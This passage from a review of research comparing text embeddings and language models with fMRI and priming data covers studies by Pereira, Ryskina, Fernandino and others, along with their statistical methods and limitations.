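Purity is too coarse a standard for calling vectors nearly perfect. The random vectors also have a purity of 1, and they contain no meaning beyond the categories. Purity can also count a sensible grouping as a mistake, such as placing *refrigerator* with the kitchen items, because the test lists it as a man-made object, together with *bell* and *watch*. The researchers chose the nouns on the cleaned list by checking which ones their vectors sorted correctly, so a perfect score on it shows that good vectors exist for some nouns. The list leaves out hard cases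 such as *bear* and *saw*.

The study could not show whether text vectors capture the difference between *celery* and *corn* as the brain does. Bullinaria and Levy built a second series of artificial scans with finer distinctions by compressing text vectors with SVD, treating the resulting numbers as voxels and adding noise. Without noise, the model still got about 30% of the individual same-category predictions wrong on the cleaned list. Adding up to 360 more training words made it nearly perfect. With a realistic amount of noise, however, accuracy levelled off at 0.65 after about 300 words.

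The 60-noun test therefore has too few nouns, as well as too much noise, for fine distinctions. But the researchers made these artificial scans from the same kind of text statistics as the vectors, so the vectors were bound to contain the information needed to tell *celery* from *corn*. Nobody knows whether that is also true for scans of real brains.

Later work mostly supports the claim about the scans. In 2016, for example, Anderson's team got higher accuracy when they averaged the nine participants' brain similarities. Beinborn and colleagues scored 0.57 with all voxels and 0.65 to 0.67 with 500 well-chosen ones, so the limit depends partly on how researchers process the scans.

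Fodor (2025), in *How well do language models describe the brain?*, reanalysed six later fMRI datasets with 74 participants in total. Large language models usually did modestly better than static embeddings, though the advantage varied between datasets. Noisy scans could explain the small advantage, as could a large overlap in what the two kinds of vectors contain.

Bullinaria and Levy recommended that future experiments use many more than 60 words, spread over several sessions so that participants don't tire. They also suggested presenting the words without drawings, for example as speech, and trying tasks other than listing properties.

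## Pereira 2018 and Ryskina 2025: the same concept as sentence, picture and word cloud

Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, followed most of Bullinaria and Levy's recommendations. They scanned people thinking about 180 concepts, each presented as a sentence, a picture and a cloud of related words. They wanted to build a decoder that could recover the meaning of any text, including abstract text, from a reader's brain activity. Other researchers have since used the data to ask whether language models predict the brain's response to a concept or only to the words that express it.

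### Sampling 180 words from an embedding space

A scanning session can fit a few hundred stimuli at most, because each needs several repetitions and the fMRI signal is slow. To cover as much meaning as possible with so few words, Pereira and colleagues started from GloVe vectors for 29,805 common English words. They calculated the cosine between every pair and grouped words that had similar cosines with the rest of the vocabulary, which produced 200 clusters with a median size of 150 words. Some clusters matched familiar categories, such as dwellings or body parts, and others contained virtues or manners of speaking. The researchers dropped 20 clusters that were hard to interpret and picked one word by hand to represent each of the other 180.

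The list has 128 nouns, 22 verbs, 29 adjectives and adverbs, and one function word. It includes *bird*, *table* and *seafood*, but also *ignorance*, *deceive* and *willingly*, which have no counterparts among the 60 nouns used in 2008.

Each concept came with six sentences, six pictures and a cloud of five words from its cluster. For *bird*, one sentence was "The bird flew around the cage", and the cloud contained *nest*, *flock*, *mating*, *beak* and *winged*. The concept word appeared in all three formats, including next to every picture. Participants had to think about the word's meaning in context, and they could tell from the context whether *bar* meant a place to drink or a piece of metal. The GloVe vector for *bar* mixes both meanings.

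Sixteen people spent one two-hour session on each format and saw each concept four to six times per session. The sentence or picture was new every time. A voxel that responds to the outline of one drawing therefore has less influence than in the 2008 study, which showed the same drawing of a concept every time.

### Decoding a vector from a brain image

Most of the studies on the 60 nouns predicted brain images from word vectors. Pereira and colleagues did the reverse, using a separate ridge regression to predict each of the 300 numbers in a word's GloVe vector from voxel responses. The regressions use the 5,000 most informative of about 50,000 voxels. Together they turn a new brain image into a vector, which the researchers can compare with the vector of any word in the vocabulary, including words for which no one has recorded a brain image.

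The researchers trained the decoder on 170 words, decoded the remaining ten, and repeated this until they had a decoded vector for all 180. They then tested whether two decoded vectors could be matched to the right two words. Chance is again 0.50:

| Brain images | Mean accuracy | Participants significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three formats | 0.77 | 16 of 16 |
| Pictures | 0.73 | 16 of 16 |
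| Sentences | 0.69 | 10 of 16 |
| Word clouds | 0.64 | 7 of 16 |

The average does best at least partly because it combines about three times as many presentations, which cancels noise. When the researchers ranked all 180 words by their similarity to a decoded vector, the right word came about 48th on average. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues, in *Improving Brain Decoding Methods and Evaluation*, used the same data to train a classifier on the much harder task of naming the exact word. It was right 2.6% of the time for a new person and 4.2% after further training on that person's scans, compared with 0.6% for random guessing.

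An accuracy of 0.77 is harder to reach in Pereira's experiment than on the 60 nouns, where even random vectors reached about 0.8 if they grouped the nouns by category. Because each of Pereira's words comes from a different cluster, the decoder has to use broader relations, such as *bird* and *dog* both being animals, but it also rarely has to distinguish words as similar as *celery* and *corn*.

### Two sets of sentences

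Pereira and colleagues next applied the decoder to scans of people reading sentences, though they had not trained it on sentences. The first set has 384 sentences in 96 passages, on 24 topics such as musical instruments, crimes and natural disasters. Each topic has four passages (for musical instruments, one is about the clarinet and another about the accordion), and each passage has four sentences in the style of Wikipedia. The second set has 243 sentences in 72 passages, on 24 other topics such as skiing, dreams and bone fractures. A third of these passages are first- or third-person narratives. The project's funding agency wrote the second set, and the researchers scanned people reading it only after handing over the decoder, so they could not adjust the decoder to it.

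As the target for each sentence, they averaged the GloVe vectors of its content words. The table gives the share of sentence pairs that the decoder matched correctly:

| The two sentences come from | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Different topics (accordion, butterfly) | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Different passages on one topic (accordion, clarinet) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| The same passage (both about the accordion) | 0.68 | 0.70 |

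All participants scored above chance in every row. This is good evidence that the link between vectors and brain activity holds for words and formats other than those used to estimate it. The decoder also worked, though less accurately, when limited to a single brain network. For sentences on different topics in the first set, accuracy was 0.75 with the language network alone and 0.65 with the visual network alone.

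The scores probably overstate the method's accuracy a little. Only eight people read the first set and six the second, and the researchers favored participants whose scans had decoded well in the word experiment. Averaging word vectors also ignores word order. "The dog chased the bear" and "The bear chased the dog" have the same vector, so the decoder can recover what a sentence is about but not who did what to whom.

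The choice of vectors made little difference. Word2vec and *skip-thought* vectors gave similar results to GloVe. Skip-thought vectors come from a program that reads a whole sentence and tries to reconstruct the sentences before and after it. In *Does the brain represent words?*, Gauthier and Ivanova (2018) extended the comparison, using the 384 sentences to decode vectors for seven models, each built for a different task. They then ranked all the sentences by similarity to each decoded vector. Random guessing would rank the right sentence around 192nd on average.

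Four kinds of vectors did about equally well: GloVe, skip-thought, vectors from a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another, and vectors from a model trained on how sentences connect in a text. With these, the correct sentence ranked around 100th at best. Vectors from a translation model and from a model that matches captions to images did less well but still beat chance. Only vectors from a model trained to detect positive or negative sentiment did not beat chance.

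Gauthier and Ivanova argue that successful decoding leaves open what the brain is computing, because vectors designed for very different purposes, such as translating into French, share enough information to pass the test. The test can show that several embeddings are predictive proxies, but not which one's content is most like the brain's. Minnema and Herbelot (2019), in *From Brain Space to Distributional Space*, reached a similar conclusion from a linguistic perspective. A state-of-the-art decoder scored very well on the usual measures, but the vectors it produced matched the structure of the original embedding space unexpectedly poorly.

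Despite these limits, the 627 sentences became a standard benchmark for language models, most prominently in a 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf's team.

### Does the word list favour GloVe?

Pereira's team used GloVe both to choose the concepts and to decode them. The clustering spreads the 180 words across GloVe's space, so no two are likely to have nearly identical GloVe vectors. Some may be much closer together in another embedding, which divides up meaning differently. GloVe also influenced what participants read. The word clouds consist entirely of words from the concept's GloVe cluster, and 93% of the sentences contain at least one other representative word from it. Someone who reads *bird* among *nest*, *flock* and *beak* is responding partly to these other words from its GloVe cluster.

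In *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) found a possible sign of this bias when they used representational similarity analysis to compare ten models with the same brain data. For the picture format, GloVe fitted the language network better than BERT and two large language models, Mistral and Llama 3. Bavaresco and colleagues think the likely reason is how the words were selected.

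Another possible explanation is that the text-only models received just the concept word in this comparison, because they can't process pictures. A single word suits GloVe, which never uses context, but gives a transformer little context to use. With full sentences as input, GloVe was no longer ahead of all the larger models. The two explanations could both be right, and separating them would require a word list that wasn't drawn from an embedding space. The sentence experiments partly meet this condition, since the researchers wrote the passages independently of the 180 words, and decoding still worked. But that doesn't rule out that GloVe had an advantage over other vectors in the word experiment.

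### Voxels that respond to a concept in every format

In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the three formats to look for brain regions that respond to a concept however it is presented. Language models have mostly been compared with the brain's language network, which responds to sentences. If a model predicts activity there, it might be because the model and the network both process wording, such as grammar and familiar phrases.

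For each voxel, Ryskina and colleagues made three lists of 180 average responses, one response per concept. They defined the voxel's *semantic consistency* as the mean correlation between the lists:

C = [ r(S, P) + r(S, W) + r(W, P) ] / 3

S, P and W are the lists for sentences, pictures and word clouds, and r is the ordinary correlation. A voxel that responds strongly to *bird* and weakly to *art* in every format has a high C. A voxel that responds to bright colours may respond strongly to some pictures, but those concepts will not stand out in its responses to sentences, so its C will be near zero.

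To find reliable voxels, the researchers split the stimuli into two halves and shuffled the concepts 1,000 times within each. A voxel counted as consistent if its C beat at least 95% of the shuffled values in both halves. They mapped these voxels for 17 people and looked for sizeable clusters of brain areas where they were common. Three regions remained, all in the left hemisphere:

| Region | Voxels | Response to sentences minus response to non-words | Position |
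|---|---|---|---|
| 1: superior temporal | 975 | 0.59 | Overlaps the language network |
| 2: inferior frontal | 675 | 0.13 | Borders the language network |
| 3: ventral temporal | 646 | −0.16 | Overlaps visual areas |

The third column comes from a separate scan in which participants read sentences and strings of made-up words. Region 3 responds slightly more to the made-up words than to the sentences, so by this measure it is not a language region. Consistent voxels do not make up most of any region. Most participants had only about 10 to 20 of them in each.

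### Consistent areas are easier to predict

Ryskina's team then tested 15 transformers. Eleven work with text only: four sizes of GPT-2, six versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Vicuna. The other four are *vision-language models*, which also take images as input. For each stimulus the researchers extracted a contextual embedding and used ridge regression to predict the response of each voxel. They divided the cortex into 360 areas and compared two numbers per area, how well the models predicted it and how common consistent voxels were in it. For pictures they used only the vision-language models. The correlations across areas were:

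| Format | Correlation | After dividing by the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Word clouds | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Pictures | 0.17 | 0.02 |

For text, areas with more consistent voxels are clearly easier to predict. Noise alone can produce such a correlation, because a voxel with a noisy signal can neither respond consistently across formats nor be predicted well, whatever it represents. The right-hand column therefore shows the correlation after correcting for the noise ceiling. No participant saw the same stimulus twice, so Ryskina and colleagues estimated the ceiling from how similar responses were across participants. The correction removes a good part of the effect for sentences and less of it for word clouds.

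For pictures, almost no relation remains. The researchers attribute the low figure to a group of visual cortex areas. Vision-language models predict these areas well because the models receive the same image as the participant, but the areas respond to what the image looks like and have no consistent preference for concepts. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the finding across the whole cortex applies only to text.

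The researchers sorted the voxels in each of the three regions into quarters by consistency and into quarters by language response, so they could vary one while holding the other fixed. Among voxels with a similar language response, predictions improved as consistency rose, in every region and for every format, including pictures. In region 3, prediction accuracy had an average correlation of 0.33 with consistency and 0.01 with language response.

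In region 3, how well the models predict a voxel's activity doesn't depend on how strongly that voxel responds to language. It should if the models predicted brain activity only because they capture wording. The models must therefore share something other than sentence processing with this region, and Ryskina and colleagues suggest that it is conceptual meaning that doesn't depend on the format.

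### The concept or the printed word?

The three formats share a printed word as well as a concept. For example, the word *bird* appeared in bold in the sentence, in the cloud and beside the picture. A voxel that responds to the word's appearance, such as its length, would give similar responses in all three formats and count as semantically consistent. This possibility is most troubling for region 3, which Ryskina and colleagues describe as adjacent to the visual word form area, an area involved in recognising written words.

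The language test doesn't rule out a response to the printed word itself. It subtracts the response to made-up words from the response to sentences, so a region that responds to any string of letters would score around zero, as would a region that ignores text. The printed word probably doesn't explain everything, since the models' vectors mostly reflect how words are used, not how they look. But word length did help to predict brain images in the 2010 follow-up by Just and colleagues. An experiment with unlabelled pictures and spoken sentences would be a cleaner test.

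Evidence from a different design supports the conceptual reading. *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers can transfer* reports that encoding models trained on people's responses to stories can predict responses to movies, and vice versa. The transfer works best in regions that represent conceptual meaning, and printed labels can't explain it because the movies don't show one in every scene.

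Even so, good prediction in a visual region doesn't imply that the region organises concepts the way language does. *Monkey See, Model Knew* compared the visual cortex responses of four people and six macaques to the same 1,000 captioned photographs. Models trained only on text predicted the responses of both species in markedly similar ways. Macaques have no language, so text vectors must predict visual responses simply because descriptions of the world contain information about how things look. Region 3's consistent responses to sentences are better evidence for concepts than its predictability from text vectors, because a sentence doesn't show participants the thing it describes.

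### How flexible fitting hides differences between vectors

The most important result for choosing an extraction method is that the 15 models predicted brain activity about equally well, although they range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Ryskina and colleagues attribute this to their procedure. For each model, region and format, they used the layer and the way of combining tokens that gave the best predictions. They also chose the ridge penalty λ anew for each round of training, from 60 values between 10⁻³⁰ and 10²⁹. This gives every model its best possible score but, as they write, obscures the differences between models.

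A simple case shows how. Suppose model B's vectors are model A's with every number multiplied by 10. With the same λ, ridge regression would give different predictions, because B needs smaller weights and so incurs a smaller penalty. If the researcher makes λ 100 times larger for B, the predictions become identical. Without a penalty, regression can undo much more than a change of scale. Let X be the table of A's vectors and XM the table of B's, where M is any matrix that has an inverse. If the weights p work for A, then M⁻¹p works exactly as well for B:

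(XM)(M⁻¹p) = Xp

M can stretch some directions so much that *bird* ends up closer to *money* than to *dog*. B would then be a much worse structural proxy than A, yet both would get the same encoding score. Equal scores after flexible fitting mean that both sets of vectors contain the useful information somewhere, but not that the vectors are alike or that it doesn't matter how they were extracted.

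Research on vision supports the same conclusion. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tested how well various measures distinguish between kinds of artificial vision models and between regions of the human visual cortex. Linear prediction and other flexible mappings did substantially worse than stricter measures.

Some differences between extraction methods were still visible with this procedure. Vectors from before the first layer, which don't yet depend on context, predicted responses to sentences less well than vectors from the middle layers. The gap was smaller for word clouds and pictures, as you would expect, since they have little or no grammar to process.

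Ryskina and colleagues also ran a representational similarity analysis, which has no weights to fit. All 15 models matched the three regions better than a shuffled baseline did. Larger models still had no clear advantage over smaller ones, so flexible regression can't be the only reason size made no clear difference, although the researchers again picked the best layer for each model. *Instruction tuning*, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, gave no clear advantage either. Vision-language models given only text did about as well as the text-only models they were built on. Adding the pictures improved the match, most in region 3.

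Bavaresco and colleagues did find differences between models when they used similarity analysis on the same dataset. For sentences, the correlation with the language network was 0.10 for VisualBERT, a vision-language model built on BERT, and significantly lower for BERT itself. For pictures, VisualBERT reached 0.48 in the visual network when it received the picture as input. When the researchers gave the models only the concept word, VisualBERT's score fell sharply, while the score of LXMERT, another vision-language model, hardly changed and became the highest.

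They had first averaged the participants' brain similarities, which reduces noise and may explain why they detected differences that Ryskina's team did not report. The differences for sentences are still small, and they are based on 180 words whose pairs, like those of the 60 nouns, are not independent of each other.

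## Fernandino 2022 and its successors: text statistics against ratings of experience

Researchers can also build a word's vector by asking people to rate their experience of the thing it names. In 2022, Fernandino and colleagues tested whether such ratings, text vectors or category hierarchies best matched how similarly the brain represents different concepts. The ratings matched best, and the text vectors seemed to add nothing to them. Later studies mostly confirm that ratings do well, but several find that text vectors add something.

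### Rating words on 65 attributes

Property norms describe a bird by features such as *wings* and *feathers*. Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, object that these features are concepts too, with features of their own, so a list of them never reaches the basic components of meaning. Nor does the brain have a system dedicated to feathers. They drew up 65 *experiential attributes* instead, choosing aspects of experience for which physiology, brain imaging and studies of patients point to a distinguishable system in the brain. Raters saw a noun and judged to what degree they thought of the thing in ways like these:

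| Domain | Attribute | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Colour | Whether it has a characteristic colour |
| Movement | Lower limb | Whether it goes with actions of the leg or foot |
| Space | Landmark | Whether it has a fixed place, as on a map |
| Time | Duration | Whether it is an event of predictable length |
| Social life | Communication | Whether people use it to communicate |
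| Emotion | Fearful | Whether it makes the rater afraid |

Online workers rated 535 words on a set of attributes, using a scale from 0 to 6. In each session, a worker rated one word on every attribute that made sense for its part of speech, even if the attribute didn't suit that particular word. For example, a worker might have to rate whether a shoe is an event of predictable length. An answer of "not applicable" counted as 0. Binder and colleagues dropped nearly 7% of the sessions because the answers differed too much from other workers' answers. They averaged the remaining sessions, about 29 per word, for each attribute to form the word's vector.

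*Semantic Cognition*, from the Medical College of Wisconsin, compares the rating vector for *agreement* with those for *egg* and *bicycle*. *Agreement* has lower ratings for sensory and motor attributes and higher ratings for attributes related to time, social life and thought. A reader can see these differences directly in the numbers because each entry is a named attribute. But the attributes overlap. Raters hardly distinguished *pleasant* from *happy*, and 16 underlying factors accounted for 81% of the variation in the ratings of the nouns and verbs.

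### Experience, categories and text on the same scans

Fernandino and colleagues used 48 of the attributes and called the result *Exp48*. They ran two fMRI experiments, with 300 and 320 words. In the second, 36 people read nouns one at a time and rated how often they encountered each thing in daily life. Half of the nouns named objects (food, vehicles, animals and tools) and half named events (social events, negative events, sounds and acts of communication).

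The researchers used representational similarity analysis to test two experiential models (Exp48 and a coarser set of ratings), two distributional models (word2vec and GloVe), and two taxonomic models (WordNet and a simpler list of categories). All six matched the similarities between brain activity patterns well above chance, according to the Medical College of Wisconsin. Both experiential models matched them better than any of the other four.

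GloVe could score lower than Exp48 and still capture something about concepts that Exp48 misses. *Partial correlation* addresses this by removing from one model whatever the other can predict. To see what GloVe adds to Exp48, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Use a regression to predict GloVe's dissimilarity for each pair of words from Exp48's dissimilarity for the same pair.
2. Subtract the predictions from GloVe's actual values. The remainders are what GloVe has and Exp48 lacks.
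3. Correlate the remainders with the brain's dissimilarities.

If the three simple correlations are known, a formula gives nearly the same answer:

added by GloVe = (r_GB − r_GE × r_EB) / √(1 − r_GE²)

Here r_GB is the correlation between GloVe and the brain, r_GE between GloVe and Exp48, and r_EB between Exp48 and the brain. Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, report all three for the 320 nouns, as 0.14, 0.45 and 0.27. The calculation itself is not theirs:

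(0.14 − 0.45 × 0.27) / √(1 − 0.45²) = 0.02

In the other direction, what Exp48 adds to GloVe comes to 0.23. GloVe resembles the brain data only about as much as one would expect from its resemblance to Exp48. (Strictly, a partial correlation also removes Exp48 from the brain data, but that changes these values by less than 0.01.)

Fernandino's team consistently found that none of the taxonomic or distributional models predicted the similarities between brain activity patterns above chance once they controlled for Exp48. Exp48 still predicted those similarities after they controlled for any of the other models. According to the summary in Fernandino and Conant's *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* (2023), Exp48 explained everything that either text model did, plus another 17% of the explainable variance.

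The laboratory concludes that Aristotle and Locke were on the right track and that Plato and Descartes were "dead wrong". That conclusion goes well beyond the data. Similarities between concepts in adult brains can't show whether people are born with a category such as *animal* or learn it. The statistics also compare particular models rather than kinds of information. If the brain encoded patterns of word use that GloVe captures poorly but that happened to correlate with Exp48, the result would wrongly appear to reflect experience.

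The task may also have favored the experience ratings, because someone who has to say how often they encounter a hammer will probably recall using or seeing one.

### Priming without a scanner

Fernandino and Conant's companion study uses *semantic priming*, the tendency to recognise a word faster after seeing a related one, instead of the scanner and the question about daily life. Thirty-one people saw strings of letters and pressed a key to say whether each was a real word. Before each string, another word (the *prime*) appeared for 150 milliseconds, which participants were told to ignore, followed by a mask of hash marks for 50 milliseconds. Together these left little time for deliberate imagining.

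Each of the 210 real target words appeared in two sessions about a week apart, with a different prime each time. The priming effect is the difference in response time between the sessions. A model's prediction for it is the difference between two similarities:

P = similarity(target, prime B) − similarity(target, prime A)

Suppose the target is *lemon*, prime A is *treaty* and prime B is *orange*. If a model gives *orange* a similarity to *lemon* of 0.7 and *treaty* a similarity of 0.1 (invented values), it predicts a large effect of 0.6. A model that puts both primes equally far from *lemon* predicts no effect.

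Fernandino and Conant compared Exp48 with five distributional models, three taxonomic models and *Lancaster9*, a set of ratings on nine sensory and motor dimensions. Every model predicted priming, and most came close to the noise ceiling, so the simple correlations hardly separated them. The partial correlations did separate them, since none of the distributional or taxonomic models predicted priming once the researchers controlled for Exp48. When they controlled for all eight of these models at once, Exp48 still had a correlation of 0.19 with the group's average priming.

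This is good evidence that the advantage of Exp48 is not limited to brain scans or to a task about daily life. However, the choice of words limits what the result shows about text statistics. The researchers picked the primes using an average of WordNet and one of the text models, which should not have favoured Exp48. But they excluded strong associations between prime and target, which rules out most pairs like *mouse* and *cheese*. Text statistics could be expected to add most for such pairs, because the words often appear together without being alike.

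### Are ratings of experience really about experience?

Exp48 consists of people's answers to written questions. Binder and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective judgements. A rater who has only read about crocodiles can still give them a high score for *harm*. The ratings could therefore do well because people are good judges of meaning, whatever the questions are about.

Models built from human answers don't automatically predict priming better than models built from text. Fernandino and Conant tested this with *Control12*, a model built from ratings of 12 features that they considered unrelated to major brain systems, such as familiarity, complexity and number. It predicted priming, but worse than nearly all the other models. Lancaster9 did better with only nine features. In a smaller set of 97 targets, property norms failed to predict priming once the researchers controlled for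 GloVe.

The control is weaker than it looks because 11 of its 12 features closely match attributes on Binder's list of 65, including *large*, *dark*, *happy*, *path* and *music*. Binder and colleagues chose those attributes in 2016 because they saw evidence of a brain system for each. The comparison shows that some sets of ratings work better than others, but it doesn't cleanly separate ratings of experience from other ratings. A stronger control would use questions, if any exist, that are informative about a word's meaning but unrelated to experience.

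In a second check, other volunteers judged which of the two primes was more like the target. Exp48 still predicted the group's average priming after the researchers controlled for these judgements, and no other model did after correction for multiple tests. The attributes therefore contain information that people's judgements of overall similarity do not.

Another objection is that the study is circular because the researchers chose the attributes with the brain in mind and then tested them on brains. However, they based the list on earlier research into perception, movement and emotion rather than on the scans, so it was a hypothesis that could have failed. The priming results, which involve no brain data, also count against circularity.

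A list chosen by experts still has an advantage in representational similarity analysis, because the analysis uses all 300 of GloVe's entries, including those irrelevant to these nouns. Fernandino and Conant argue instead that text models have the advantage, because developers tune them to predict words, while nobody tuned Exp48 to predict anything. They expect that better weights for its attributes would raise Exp48's scores further. That is likely, but selecting useful entries would presumably help GloVe too.

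None of the replies settles whether the ratings contain information that text lacks. Anderson, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *An Integrated Neural Decoder of Linguistic and Experiential Meaning*, give a reason to expect that they do. People rarely write down what is obvious, such as that dropping something involves movement. But a weak text model may also miss information that text does contain. SCRIBE, a 2026 study, approaches the question by asking a language model for the ratings.

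### Newer embeddings add something

All the text models in the 2022 study and the priming study produce static embeddings. Fernandino and Conant concede that another kind of distributional model might explain something that Exp48 doesn't. Bavaresco and Fernández tested this with the 320 nouns and the scans from the second experiment.

They put each noun into five neutral sentences, such as "Someone mentioned the hammer", took the hidden states for the noun and averaged them. Besides BERT, they tested models that continue its training in different ways. SimCSE trains on sentences from Wikipedia, MCSE on sentences and captioned images, and CLAP on captioned sounds. VisualBERT also combines text with images. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, served as an additional comparison. The correlations were:

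| Model | Learned from | With Exp48 | With the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp48 | Ratings | | 0.27 |
| BERT | Text | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| SimCSE | Text | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| MCSE | Text and images | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| GloVe | Text | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| CLIP | Text and images | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| word2vec | Text | 0.42 | 0.125 |
| VisualBERT | Text and images | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| CLAP | Text and sounds | 0.03 | 0.00 |

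Exp48 still correlates more strongly with the brain than BERT does, but BERT comes much closer than the static models. BERT also captures some information that Exp48 does not. Bavaresco and Fernández found that BERT and SimCSE each kept more than 40% of their correlation with the brain when they controlled for Exp48.

That share sounds larger than it is, because the variance a model explains is the square of its correlation. *Variance partitioning* splits the variance that two models explain into a shared part and a part unique to each. By the formula above, BERT adds about 0.10 to Exp48, which is 1.1% of the variance in the brain's dissimilarities. BERT alone explains 0.23², or 5.3%, so the other 4.2% is shared with Exp48. The same steps for GloVe give a very different result:

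| Part of the variance | GloVe and Exp48 | BERT and Exp48 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Exp48 only | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| Embedding only | less than 0.1% | 1.1% |

These figures are rough because they start from rounded correlations, but they suggest that the 2022 finding holds for GloVe and not for text models in general. BERT captures more of what Exp48 captures than GloVe does, and a little that Exp48 misses. Exp48 still explains about three times as much on its own as BERT does, so BERT hasn't replaced the ratings either.

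For the 160 object nouns, Exp48 fitted the brain data significantly better than any of the language models. For the 160 event nouns, BERT did better than Exp48, even though Exp48 covers more than what people can see and touch. It includes attributes for time and social life, which ought to suit events. The event nouns are less concrete on average, and perhaps people learn more of what they know about a *debate* or a *funeral* through language.

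Training on images did not help. After Bavaresco and Fernández removed what the matching text-only model could predict, MCSE and VisualBERT had a correlation of 0.00 with the brain data. To give these models a better chance, the researchers rewrote the sentences to read like image captions. Every model's score rose, but the text-only models stayed ahead. The scores may have risen because each category had its own captions, with all the foods on restaurant tables and all the tools in someone's hand. Similar sentences make the hidden states of words in a category more alike, which raises scores as grouping did for the random vectors of 2013.

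A year earlier, Bavaresco and colleagues had found the opposite with Pereira's 180 concepts. Models trained on images and text tended to fit the brain better than text-only models, even when they received no picture. Pereira's participants had a sentence or a picture as context, whereas Fernandino's read single nouns. Bavaresco and Fernández suggest that single nouns may not bring enough visual knowledge to mind for a difference to show. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in their words, models and brain regions.

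### Different regions and kinds of words

The comparison so far has covered the brain's network for meaning as a whole. Carota, Nili and colleagues (2023), in *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories*, looked at regions separately. Twenty-three people silently read 96 words and pressed a button when they spotted a misspelled one. Half of the words named actions of the arm, leg or face, and half named animals, foods or tools. The researchers compared GloVe, a set of experiential ratings, and an integrative model that averages the dissimilarities from both.

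GloVe matched the similarities in the left inferior frontal and anterior temporal cortex. The experiential and integrative models matched those in the left precentral cortex, which is involved in movement, and in posterior parts of the temporal lobe. The results also differed by type of word:

| Words | Left-hemisphere regions | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Frontal and temporal cortex | Distributional and experiential |
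| Objects | Fusiform and angular gyrus | Experiential and integrative only |

Bavaresco and Fernández report that the integrative model matched more brain regions than either of the others. This fits the idea that the brain uses the two kinds of information in different places. But averaging makes a model less noisy, so the integrative model could do better even if its two halves measured much the same thing.

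The difference between actions and objects is also hard to interpret. The action words were mostly verbs and the object words mostly nouns, and raters judged the object words far more concrete (6.2 versus 3.8). Grammar, concreteness or the kind of thing named could each explain why GloVe matched one group and not the other.

Text vectors also fit different regions for different kinds of concept. *Indirect experiential grounding* describes earlier studies of concrete concepts, which found similarities based on text mainly in areas that combine information from several senses, and less in areas such as the motor cortex. For abstract scientific concepts, the study found such similarities in visual and motor cortex. A match in a sensory or motor area could therefore come from text statistics as well as from ratings of experience.

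### Combining both models to decode sentences

Anderson and colleagues tested on sentences whether the two kinds of vectors work better together than separately. They reanalysed scans of 14 people who had read 240 short sentences, such as "The family survived the powerful hurricane", 6 or 12 times each. They represented each sentence by adding up the vectors for its content words, using either GloVe vectors or vectors of all 65 attributes.

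The researchers used the similarity-based decoding described earlier. Before each test, they removed every training sentence that shared a content word with either test sentence. If *family* occurred in a test sentence, the program was trained on no scans of other sentences containing it. Each model produced a table of match scores between the two sentences and the two brain images. To combine the models, the researchers averaged their tables and chose the better pairing.

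GloVe and the ratings were about equally accurate, and combining them was significantly more accurate than using either alone. In the 2022 study of single words, however, several of the same researchers, including Binder and Fernandino, found that ratings clearly outperformed GloVe. Reading a sentence may draw more on knowledge of how words go together than reading a single word does. The studies also scored models differently, since a model can get a pair right without matching the full pattern of similarities.

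Anderson and colleagues take the gain as evidence that the brain activity contained both linguistic and experiential information. The gain shows that the models made different mistakes, but it doesn't prove that there were two kinds of information in the brain, because averaging two noisy measurements of the same thing also produces a gain. The researchers' reasoning also assumes that GloVe captures all the meaning that text contains, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption and unlikely to be strictly true.

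The evidence for two kinds of information would be stronger if each model helped with different sentences. Anderson and colleagues found some sign of this. Adding GloVe to the ratings helped more when a sentence contained an abstract word, but the average correlation between the improvement and the concreteness of the sentence's most abstract word was only −0.08. The sentences that gained most include "The family was happy" and "The patient survived", while "The team lost the football in the forest" did worse when GloVe was added. They could not find a common theme. The evidence that ratings help with concrete sentences is weaker still, with a correlation of 0.045.

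Both models also left much of the signal unexplained. When the researchers decoded one person's scans using other people's scans in place of a model, the results showed that the models could be improved considerably. The combination of GloVe and the 65 ratings is therefore a better predictive proxy than either alone, but it is still incomplete.

### People with aphasia

If similarities between concepts in the brain depended heavily on language, damage to language might disturb them. In 2026, Swiderski and colleagues examined this using the scans discussed earlier in connection with noise, in which people with aphasia and healthy adults silently thought of features for each picture. They compared Exp48 with WordNet, word2vec and GloVe.

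Exp48 fitted the similarities in brain activity best in both groups. The researchers also identified the pictured concepts well above chance in both groups. For people with aphasia, this accuracy was unrelated to their scores on language tests. Swiderski and colleagues conclude that the experiential structure of concepts remains robust despite the language impairment.

The result is consistent with an experiential account, but it doesn't show that concepts are independent of language. The participants' aphasia was mild to moderate, and on average they could name about 77% of the pictures in a standard test. They also did well on tests of conceptual knowledge, averaging 94% on one that uses only pictures. With only six people with aphasia, the study could have detected only a very strong correlation between decoding and language scores, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the two are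 unrelated.

The task also favoured Exp48. Participants saw every object and had practised naming specific features of the kind therapists use to help people find words. The text models were again word2vec and GloVe. The study did not test whether Exp48 would keep its lead over BERT in people with severe aphasia, or with abstract words that no picture can show.

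## Toneva and Wehbe, 2019, and after: choosing a layer and a context in a transformer

Word2vec has one vector for *kitten*, which a researcher can look up. A transformer computes new vectors every time the word occurs, so the researcher has to choose which to use. In 2019, Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe showed that this choice affects how well a model predicts brain activity. Later studies have measured how much context improves the predictions, but it is less clear what information context adds.

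### One word, many vectors

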